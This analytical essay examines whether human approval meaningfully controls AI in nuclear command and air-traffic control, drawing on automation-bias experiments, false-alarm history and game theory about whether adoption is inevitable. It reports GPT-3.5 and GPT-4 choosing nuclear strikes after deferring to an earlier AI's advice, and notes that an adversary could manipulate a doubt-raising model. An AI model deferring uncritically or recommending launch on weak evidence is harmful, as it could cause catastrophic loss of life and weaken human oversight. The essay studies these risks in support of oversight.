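Human approval makes these systems safer only if the person approving has evidence that did not come through the machine, time to examine it, training in how the machine fails, and real freedom to refuse. Officials usually promise human approval but say little about these conditions. Such promises long predate language models. In June 1980, after American computers had repeatedly given false warnings of Soviet missile attacks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). People caught those errors, but they relied on clues that an LLM's errors might not provide.

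### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Human approval offers little protection against omissions, because nobody can review a warning that never appeared or a report that the summary left out.

This problem gets worse when the machine also supplies the evidence. The commanders who prepared to intercept the Chinese ship could have said no, but they were reading a chatbot's conclusion in the form of an ordinary intelligence report.

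Time pressure also makes people more likely to approve, because accepting a recommendation takes a second, while rejecting it may mean finding contrary evidence, explaining it to a superior and taking the blame for the delay.

People also lose skills they stop using. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed more errors in manual flying. A warning officer who has read only AI summaries for five years could lose the ability to tell when a summary contradicts the raw sensor data.

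### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was correct.

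Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more trusting than none. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds.

Switching was sometimes right, since much of the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own judgement. The experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of how much harm that reliance does.

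Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds counted and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

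The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make stubbornness a bigger problem than deference. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The public's rate is based on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 1,560). There should be far fewer rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant.

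The lower rate among cadets suggests that military training helps, but doesn't establish it, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did and knew more about AI. The test also put no lives at risk.

A smaller survey experiment, run for an undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a position more like that of someone facing a missile warning. In each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. Participants learned the outcome of each of the first four crises. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

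In the fifth crisis, 8.8% of participants without AI advice launched nuclear weapons, compared with 31.4% of those whose AI had been reliable until then and 9.1% of those whose AI had made one glaring mistake in an earlier crisis. These percentages fit 3 out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44 people, so the main result depends on about eight people. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants might have deferred to any confident expert. The 9.1% result is still encouraging, because it suggests that seeing a machine fail in training can restore some healthy doubt.

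The experiment also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the participants' place, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are old, but the result is a reason not to use one LLM to approve another's recommendations. If the second model sees the first one's answer, its agreement may add little evidence that the answer is right.

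### What a "99% accurate" alarm means

Even a careful officer can go wrong if all they know about a warning system is its accuracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack being under way at any given check is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

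Out of 10 million checks, 100 would take place during an attack, and the system would sound the alarm in 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

An officer told only that the system is "99% accurate" would probably conclude after an alarm that an attack was 99% likely, about a hundred times too high. The 99% is the chance that the system raises an alarm when there is an attack. To work out how likely an attack is after an alarm, the officer also needs the false-alarm rate and how likely an attack was beforehand.

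A second warning system changes the answer a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table assumes that both systems have the same error rates.

| Situation | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One system sounds an alarm | about 1% |
| A second, independent system also sounds an alarm | about 91% |
| The second system shows nothing | about 0.01% |
| One system sounds an alarm in a crisis, when the chance beforehand was 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

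If both systems draw on the same corrupted data, the second alarm adds no evidence, and the chance that the alarm is real stays at 1%. An AI that merges sensor reports could therefore make an alarm look 91% likely to be real when it is almost certainly false.

The last row shows how an LLM outside nuclear command could matter. If its mistaken briefing convinced leaders that war was a hundred times more likely than it was, they would have reason to think the same alarm had about an even chance of being real.

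### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture, which looked like an all-out attack, appeared at four command posts, including the Pentagon's, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and at least ten fighters took off. The plane from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. After about six minutes, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

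According to the National Security Archive, the simulated attack came from software that was testing the computers, and it somehow moved to the live display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of North American air defence, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

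*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* may be wrong that this alarm would have fooled an AI limited to sensor data. The false data entered the system after the sensors, whose own reports helped expose it. Software that read each sensor separately might have caught the error, but software that read only the combined display could not have.

Two more alarms followed on 3 and 6 June 1980. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced them to a faulty chip that put twos where messages should have had zeros. On 3 June, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

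An LLM's mistake might provide none of these clues. Its summary would probably describe a coherent attack, and every command post that received it would see the same thing. Officers who read only the summary would also miss the first clue.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. At three in the morning, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that about 250 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June fits better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and its fault produced twos, consistent with the reported 2,200 missiles.

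Officers at the time had plenty of practice with ambiguous warnings. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four alarms in that period, some from other causes, led to the next level of conference, and none led to the highest level, which would have included the president. An AI that removed most false alarms would spare staff a lot of work, but they would have less experience when a convincing one got through.

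### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the alert was at the system's highest confidence level, and protocol required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report it immediately. Petrov instead told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

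Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but his report influenced what his superiors believed. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two reasons for his doubt: a real American attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles, and the warning system was new and relatively untested. In the calculation above, this is equivalent to starting with a low probability for such an attack and giving the alarm little weight.

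The Stanley Center argues that another officer in 1983 might well have trusted the system, and an officer today might be less willing to question it. Nobody can test the first claim, but a modern system could weaken both of Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. After years of reliable service, it would no longer seem untested. If it included an LLM, it could also generate a plausible explanation for an attack with only five missiles, such as an attempt to kill the leadership before a larger strike.

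Petrov's success is also a weak basis for a safety policy. He later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. An officer with the same doubts could reasonably have passed the warning on, and if the attack had been real, Petrov's decision would have delayed his country's response.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich gave a Russian airliner over Überlingen, in southern Germany, an instruction that conflicted with the correct one from its automatic collision-avoidance system. The airliner and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet. The controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and a visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone.

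The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision avoidance device (TCAS) issued a command to climb, while the cargo plane's device issued a command to descend. The cargo crew complied, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the TCAS commands. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

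German investigators found that the controller had acted too late and that the Russian crew had followed his instruction instead of the device's. They also criticised the Swiss air-traffic company for tolerating a single controller at night, and the international rules of the time for not making clear which instruction took priority.

A human controller was in charge when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002, but he was overloaded and lacked vital information. If both crews had followed their collision-avoidance devices, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. When there are only seconds to act, letting a person overrule a narrow, well-tested machine can be more dangerous than following it. This argument doesn't apply to an LLM, because nobody has tested one to the same standard.

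### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

Überlingen supports a broader argument for AI, that people working without it also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule giving people the final say would not have saved the passengers.

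Better software could also catch false alarms. After the 1980 incidents, engineers added programs that checked each outgoing warning message against the data behind it. AI might catch harder cases, such as sunlight on clouds that looks like a missile's exhaust. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to about 50%.

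Chatham House adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. A machine that reliably assessed an attack in one minute instead of four would give them three more minutes for a decision that may have to take less than ten. An LLM could also search past incidents for innocent explanations that a tired officer had missed.

These are real advantages, and they are strongest for narrow software whose error rates engineers can measure. For an LLM, nobody can yet replace the 0.1% with a trustworthy figure, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test the model on. Greater accuracy also has a drawback. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

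Faster analysis could give leaders extra minutes to check the warning, but they would lose that benefit if they planned for a faster launch instead.

The most promising use may be a model that looks only for reasons to doubt an alarm, while officers still see the sensor data directly. During the 1979 false alarm, it could have flagged that the satellites had detected no missiles. But an adversary might manipulate it into casting doubt on a real attack.

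### When approval is a real safeguard

A person approving an AI's recommendation needs to get the evidence for it by a route the AI does not control. In missile warning, that means keeping the separate satellite and radar displays and making officers consult them before they read the AI's assessment. An air-traffic controller would need a radar picture that does not pass through the model. Consulting a second AI helps only if it works from different data and is not given the first one's answer.

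The person approving a decision needs enough time to use that evidence. Traffic managers who receive a rerouting plan hours ahead can compare it with the weather forecast and phone a colleague. A controller who had to approve an LLM's instructions every few seconds could do little more than glance at them. If checking takes longer than the emergency allows, the person's approval is mostly a formality.

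Training should include practice without the software and exercises in which it gives convincing but wrong output. Operators also need to know the false-alarm rate and how to combine it with the chance of an attack. During exercises, supervisors could plant known errors in the recommendations and count how many the operators miss. This would help show whether an approval rate near 100% in normal work means that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking.

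Finally, people need permission to refuse and something safe to do instead. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had orders to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare the warning with data straight from the sensors. An officer who doubted a warning therefore no longer had to break protocol, as Petrov did, to act on that doubt.

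A safe alternative to following an LLM's output is harder to provide in air-traffic control than in nuclear command. When a controller rejects an LLM's instruction, the aircraft are still converging, so the controller has to act right away. A warning officer who doubts an alarm can usually wait for another sensor, though the delay does some harm if the attack is real.

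## Is it inevitable that AI will be given these systems?

Some form of AI will almost certainly enter the systems that support nuclear weapons, if it hasn't already. That doesn't mean a large language model will be given launch authority or the job of keeping aircraft apart. The usual argument for inevitability treats these predictions as the same, and it relies on a claim about rivalry that is true for only some uses of AI.

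The argument has four premises:

1. AI is useful in these systems.
2. Rivals will adopt it.
3. Whoever abstains loses.
4. Small steps add up to control.

The argument depends on the premise about small steps because hardly anyone starts by proposing that AI launch missiles. A state might adopt AI to predict when equipment will need repair, then to summarise reports, then to propose options, and each step makes the next one look minor.

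### Who believes which part

The best-known claim that this is inevitable comes from a Wired report of August 2025, *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable*. Matthew Gault reported it from Chicago, where Nobel laureates were meeting specialists in nuclear war. In a follow-up, Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, he writes that the dozen or so people he interviewed said combining the two was inevitable and had probably already begun. One of them, the retired Air Force general Bob Latiff, compared AI to electricity and said it would find its way into everything. But Wired also reported that none of the experts expected a chatbot to get the nuclear codes any time soon, and that nearly everyone in the field wanted humans to control nuclear decisions.

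Retellings changed the claim. Tangermann wrote in *Experts Warn That AI Is Getting Control of Nuclear Weapons* that the experts seemed to agree it was only a matter of time before an AI got hold of the nuclear codes, though he admitted that it was hard to pin down why. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money was more accurate when it called Wired's headline true "for certain values of 'mixing' and 'inevitable'".

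Major General Neuman made the most quotable claim that those who abstain from AI will lose. According to the transcript of the March 2025 panel, Air & Space Forces Association's *Next-Generation NC3* (2025), he said that if "we don't consider AI, then we're going to lose". Taken literally, he was warning against refusing to think about AI. He went on to say that AI had to be part of the next generation of nuclear command, but his example was only choosing a network path for orders.

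On the same stage, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said that the president would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. He said policy had settled this long ago and "we're not going to attempt to walk away from that". The panel treated the arrival of AI as something forced on them, but they treated keeping it out of the final decision as a choice their country had made and could stick to. General Cotton combined the two positions in 2024, when he said that keeping a human in the loop would help the United States adopt AI and "maintain our edge over our adversaries" (Breaking Defense, 2024).

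The Air Force still treats whether AI should have a role in nuclear command and control as an open question. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability* lists research questions from a missile wing and from the intelligence staff of Global Strike Command, where Neuman worked. The questions cover the risks and opportunities of AI in nuclear command and control and, if it should be kept out, where else it could be used safely.

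Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), went much further than any of these officers. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, they argued that hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles might leave a president six minutes at most to respond. They suggested that the president could choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out.

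*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore goes a little too far in claiming that nobody has seriously proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a president would have approved every option beforehand. But no person would judge whether the attack was real, and the outcome of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 depended on that judgement.

Yet Lowther and McGiffin don't claim that automation is inevitable. They write that the United States "may need" such a system, describe three alternatives, and say that their main concern is the shrinking time for a decision, whichever remedy the country chooses. They also concede that a program can't practice nuclear war over and over, as it can Go, and they expect AI to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that the United States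 should not pursue a dead hand.

### AI somewhere, and AI in the launch order

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each of the roughly 250 systems in American nuclear command has a 3% chance of acquiring some AI over the next ten years, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.97²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.9995, or about 99.95%

The chance for any particular system, such as the one that carries the president's order, is still 3%. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain that AI will be somewhere in nuclear command but know very little about where.

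The real chances are neither equal nor independent. Maintenance software is much more likely to get AI than a launch circuit, and a success in one office encourages others to try it. But the calculation shows why experts can all agree that mixing is inevitable without agreeing on anything alarming.

Latiff's comparison with electricity fits this modest prediction. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likewise describes AI as closer to an enabling technology, such as electricity or the combustion engine, than to a specific weapon. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of Power*, argue that such technologies affect military strength broadly but after a delay, largely through indirect productivity gains. If AI follows the same pattern, states have more time to decide where to use it than talk of a race implies.

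Installing electricity in every missile silo also did not settle who may fire the missiles. Designers wired the launch controls so that two officers have to turn their keys together. A useful technology does not always replace an older one quickly, either. Gebara told the panel that Air Force facilities had used floppy disks until a couple of years earlier, and added that "they weren't getting hacked".

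The premise about small steps is harder to dismiss. Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* that deterrence experts fear a "slippery slope" on which governments either give AI the power to launch or rely on its guidance so heavily that they fire when it recommends a launch. Opponents could fight a decision to give AI launch authority because it would be visible, but reliance can grow without any decision, as analysts drop their old checks one by one while every rule about human approval stays in force.

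But organisations can also become more cautious, as Strategic Air Command did when it gave its duty officer more to check after the false alarms of June 1980. It made the change only after a serious fright, which is a reason to set the limits before anyone relies on the software.

### When a rival's choice forces yours

Whether a state that keeps AI out of these systems loses by doing so depends on what the AI does. Two tables of invented payoffs illustrate this. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing between the rows, and the second is its rival's. Higher numbers are better, and for now only their order matters.

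With decision support, such as software that speeds up planning:

| | Rival abstains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adopt** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival abstains, a state gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If the rival adopts, the state gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. Adopting is better whatever the rival does, so game theorists say that it dominates. Both states therefore adopt and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither adopted. The advantage of faster planning cancels out, and each state is left with a new source of error. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in this case the inevitability argument works.

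With automated launch:

| | Rival keeps humans | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep humans** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Automate** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping humans now scores 3 instead of 2 if the rival does the same, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival automates, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that hands the launch decision to a machine adds a risk of accidental war in which its own cities would suffer. It gains little in return if its submarines could retaliate anyway. If a rival recklessly automates, the state is worse off, but copying the rival would only add a second machine that might start a war by mistake.

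The first table assumes that both sides are worse off if they both adopt AI than if they both abstain. If decision support makes both sides' assessments more accurate, they might instead be better off both adopting it, and there would be no dilemma. That may well be true of software that predicts when a radio will fail. It is much less clear for software that recommends military options, since each side would worry about what the other's software was recommending.

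The tables also suggest different remedies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that states limit themselves, and warns that agreements restricting AI would be hard to verify. If keeping humans in charge of launch is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, the state can limit itself without trusting or inspecting anyone. A mutual ban on decision support would need an agreement, and neither side could easily check the other's computers.

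### How fear changes the table

The second table assumes that a state could still retaliate after an attack. If its leaders fear that a surprise strike would kill them or cut them off from their forces before they could respond, an automatic system would have a benefit that the table leaves out. It would retaliate even if the leaders were dead, and the prospect of that retaliation might deter the strike.

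Keeping humans is worth one point more than automating in both columns of the launch table. If the fear adds more than one point to the value of automating, automating becomes the better choice. If it adds two, a state that automates alone gets 4 instead of 2, and two states that both automate get 2 each instead of 0. The launch table is then identical to the decision-support table and leads to the same race and the same bad outcome.

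Lowther and McGiffin in effect claim that new weapons have brought the United States to this point. Missile speed matters, but less than whether an attack could prevent retaliation altogether. Their first alternative, forces better able to survive a first strike, is therefore the most direct answer, because it reduces the fear of losing the ability to retaliate and leaves the decision with a person. They suggest mobile land-based missiles and acknowledge that the country would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before it responded. Their second alternative, striking first on intelligence that an attack is imminent, would depend entirely on that intelligence being correct.

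Their remaining alternative is to put the same time pressure on Russia or China by placing missiles near their borders and coasts, in the hope of pushing them to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin accept that this could be destabilising. In the table's terms, it would increase the rival's fear and so give it a reason to automate.

AI could also increase the fear. Shanahan warns that software able to locate missile submarines reliably would make a state less confident that it could retaliate. Such software, though not part of any launch system, might therefore encourage automated launch more than any improvement in the launch software would.

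Gebara described how the American system deals with the danger without automating the decision. Engineers have spread its hundreds of components across ground, air and space and based them on different technologies, so that no single method could cut the president off from the forces. He said an adversary that thought it had found such a method might conclude that "today is the day". The Air Force has also ordered a new flying command post, the E-4C, based on the Boeing 747-8. These measures are expensive, but they make a machine that could fire without a president less valuable.

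### Competition and expectation

The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes a more careful case for inevitability than most people who use the word. He defends a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. He argues that military and economic competition drives this process. Societies that fail to adopt what works lose wars or markets, so the surviving societies develop in similar ways, whatever their members wanted.

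Dafoe also holds that his opponents, who stress human choice, can be right at a smaller scale. Armies that kept to the bow lost to armies with guns over centuries and across many states, but a committee in one country can still cancel a weapon within a decade. Debates about nuclear command and air-traffic control mostly concern decisions at this smaller scale, where a handful of governments decide what a few hundred systems will do.

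The kind of competition Dafoe describes also requires that some competitors lose. Air forces fight often enough to learn which equipment works, but no nuclear-armed state has ever lost a nuclear war because its rival's command system was faster, so competition has not selected for faster systems. States instead adopt nuclear command systems based on what they believe would happen in a war, and both sides can be wrong about that for decades.

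*Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, shows how expecting a technology to advance can help make it advance. Missiles became steadily more accurate throughout the Cold War, but MacKenzie argues that this was not a natural or inevitable result of technological change. Officials and engineers expected accuracy to improve and expected the other side to pursue it, so they funded the work and based their accuracy goals on the trend. Their success then seemed to confirm that the trend had been unstoppable. Airliners used related navigation equipment, but once it could guide a plane across an ocean, manufacturers put more of their effort into cost and reliability.

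A change to the launch table shows when expectation matters most. Suppose the fear of losing the leadership adds two points to automation only if the rival has automated too, perhaps because a rival with a machine on alert seems likelier to strike without warning. If the rival keeps humans, keeping humans still pays 3 against 2. If the rival automates, automating now pays 2 against 1. Each state does best by matching the other. Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival automating:

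keeping humans: 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*

automating: 2(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 2

Keeping humans is the better choice for each side as long as it puts the probability *p* that the other will automate below one half. With the same technology, both sides could keep humans or both could automate, depending on what each expects of the other. If officials in both countries hear often enough that automation is inevitable and raise their estimate from 40% to 60%, both will automate, and the prediction will have come true because they believed it.

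MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* describes a similar effect on the public. People who think a trend is inescapable see no point in trying to influence it, so it meets less resistance. Missiles did become more accurate on both sides, as a determinist could point out, but people's expectations were part of the cause, and evidence and argument can change expectations.

### Perimeter

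The Soviet Perimeter system comes closest to a real test of the launch table. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to fear a strike against themselves. American Pershing II missiles began arriving in West Germany in late 1983, and Soviet planners believed these missiles could reach Moscow in under ten minutes.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter in which computers alone would order the retaliation, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, which draws on interviews with former officers. Fear had moved Soviet leaders most of the way to automated retaliation, but they rejected that version and built one with a crew in a bunker. Lowther and McGiffin quote Hoffman's description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order, but they don't mention the crew.

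Even a system like Perimeter had a respectable argument behind it. A leader who knows that retaliation is assured does not have to fire on an uncertain warning, so such a system can buy time in a crisis. The benefit depends on the system never registering an accident as an attack, and on a crew that would recognise the error if it did.

The United States faced the same danger and relied mainly on people. From 1961 to 1990, it kept an aircraft with a general on board in the air at all times, ready to take over if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. President Eisenhower had also authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, which was risky because it increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war. As far as anyone knows, the United States has not built its own Perimeter in the past forty years, which suggests that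 rivalry does not force each side to copy the other.

Lowther and McGiffin suggest another reason why Perimeter became somewhat less urgent. They write that once the United States knew about the system, it signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. The timing is doubtful, because Perimeter became widely known in the West only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, though intelligence agencies may have known of it sooner. Still, it is plausible that a state can reduce its rival's interest in automation by threatening the rival's leaders less.

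### The automation the FAA gave up

In the early 1980s, the FAA planned to let computers keep aircraft apart en route. The need was urgent because President Reagan had dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers in August 1981. Under the programme, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), computers would first predict conflicts, then suggest solutions for a controller to approve. In the third and final stage, which planners expected around the end of the century, computers would work out safe routes and send clearances directly to the cockpit, while controllers supervised and dealt with exceptions.

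This schedule matched the small-steps premise. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, warned the FAA as early as 1981 that controllers who only watched would struggle to take over if the computers failed. They recommended a design in which people kept doing part of the work.

Problems with the computer system ended the plan before that argument could. AERA was meant to run on the Advanced Automation System, which IBM won the contract to build in 1988 as a replacement for the FAA's ageing control-room equipment. The software was far harder to write than expected, and the FAA kept changing its requirements. The estimated cost rose from about $2.5 billion to about $7 billion, and in 1994 the agency cancelled or cut back most of the project.

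The part of AERA that predicted conflicts survived. MITRE turned it into a tool that predicts them up to 20 minutes ahead and lets a controller test a route change before issuing it. The FAA installed the tool at its en route centres, where controllers still gave the instructions. NASA researchers revived the idea of fully automated separation in the 2000s, but that version never entered service either.

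The FAA left the separation of aircraft to people because it ran out of money and patience, not on principle. Still, the episode counts against the claim that small steps toward automation eventually give machines control, because the agency took the early steps, found them useful and has gone no further for decades. It could stop there because no other country gained anything from the failure. Aircraft kept flying, though American passengers had more delays than they might have had otherwise.

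### Patriot, where speed won

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires interceptors at incoming aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In its automatic mode, it fires at any target that meets set criteria unless the operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The automatic mode exists because operators may have very little time to act. A ballistic missile arriving at 1.5 kilometres a second covers the last 30 kilometres in 20 seconds, so an operator who spent 15 seconds on checks would leave only five for the interception.

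Every part of the inevitability argument holds for missile defence. Automation is useful, adversaries do fire fast missiles, and a defender who waits will fail to stop them. Other countries have also concluded that they should automate their missile defences and the guns that protect warships.

In the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with good results, but they also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* that the F/A-18 was shot down after an officer ordered the launchers made ready because a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired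 as soon as the launchers were ready.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more human control. The Army had automated the system for speed, but it could still change how much control it gave the software and in which conditions.

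Patriot differs from a nuclear launch system in ways that explain why restraint failed for Patriot but has held for nuclear launch. A late interception is useless, whereas a submarine can retaliate hours after an attack. A mistaken interception kills the people in one aircraft, while a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and provoke retaliation. Patriot crews also fire at real targets in wars, so although their errors kill people, the Army learns from those errors and can correct them.

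Patriot also doesn't support the case for language models. Its automation is narrow software that classifies radar tracks by speed, height and course. When seconds matter, this software will outperform a slower LLM. An LLM is most useful when the material is text and staff have hours to read it. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for tasks where nobody would want an LLM, so a planner who wants one for nuclear command needs a different reason.

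### Is there a race in air-traffic control?

Countries do not compete in this way over air-traffic control. If Germany let software keep its aircraft apart, planes over Ohio would be no less safe, and the United States would lose no territory. Each country's outcome would depend almost entirely on its own choice. Companies compete to sell control software, and some European airports invite rival bids to run their towers, but a country can wait to see how an early adopter fares and buy the system later.

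The pressure to automate air-traffic control comes from cost and staffing. Bryan Bedford estimates that better planning could save about a billion dollars a month, which gives the FAA a strong reason to use SMART whatever China or Europe does. Abstaining would therefore cost a government money, and it can weigh that known cost against the risk of a collision. It can also address the staffing shortage directly by paying to train more controllers.

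Drones could change this more than foreign competition does. If delivery companies fly tens of thousands of them over a city, no number of controllers could direct them by voice, and plans for low-altitude drone traffic already rely on software for most of the separation. That software need not be a language model or take over the airspace that airliners use. Aviation authorities also decide how many drones may fly, and where.

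## Is inevitability claimed in order to create urgency?

Companies and officials use claims of inevitability to hurry others, but there is little public evidence that they privately think the claims are false. The charge applies less to people who warn of catastrophe, most of whom want quick action because they think the outcome can still change.

The charge mixes three arguments. Companies that sell AI tell customers to adopt it now or fall behind. Officials tell their governments to adopt it or lose to a rival. Critics say that people who warn of catastrophe first assume that somebody will hand dangerous systems to AI, then demand immediate action.

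If something is inevitable, acting quickly cannot prevent it. Urgency makes sense only if something else is still undecided, such as who will benefit or what rules will apply. An airline can believe both that AI is coming to flight planning and that early buyers will save the most fuel. But it is contradictory to say that AI will certainly receive launch authority and that people must act now to stop this.

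### Adopt now, or fall behind

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that companies that sell AI keep announcing the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because the prospect attracts investment. AGI is a loose term for AI that could match people at most mental work. The institute argues that the thought of a competitor building it anyway adds a "veneer of inevitability". It also points to an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. The agreement shows that the companies have a commercial interest in the forecast, though they may still believe it.

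The institute adds that the supposed race gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. Claiming that there is a race can therefore slow down regulators as well as hurry investors.

In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, Garrison Lovely (2025) finds a similar belief among the people who run AI companies. He quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", and says people at these companies often argue that if they don't build AGI, someone less responsible will. Lovely replies that people have held back tempting technologies before. In the 1970s, biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under rules. The example is less reassuring for weapons, because the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme.

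Not every executive tells customers to hurry. The aviation chief executive quoted in *Air traffic control isn’t the place for AI, aviation CEO says* (Higgins, 2025) thinks people should "never really give the full reins to a computer".

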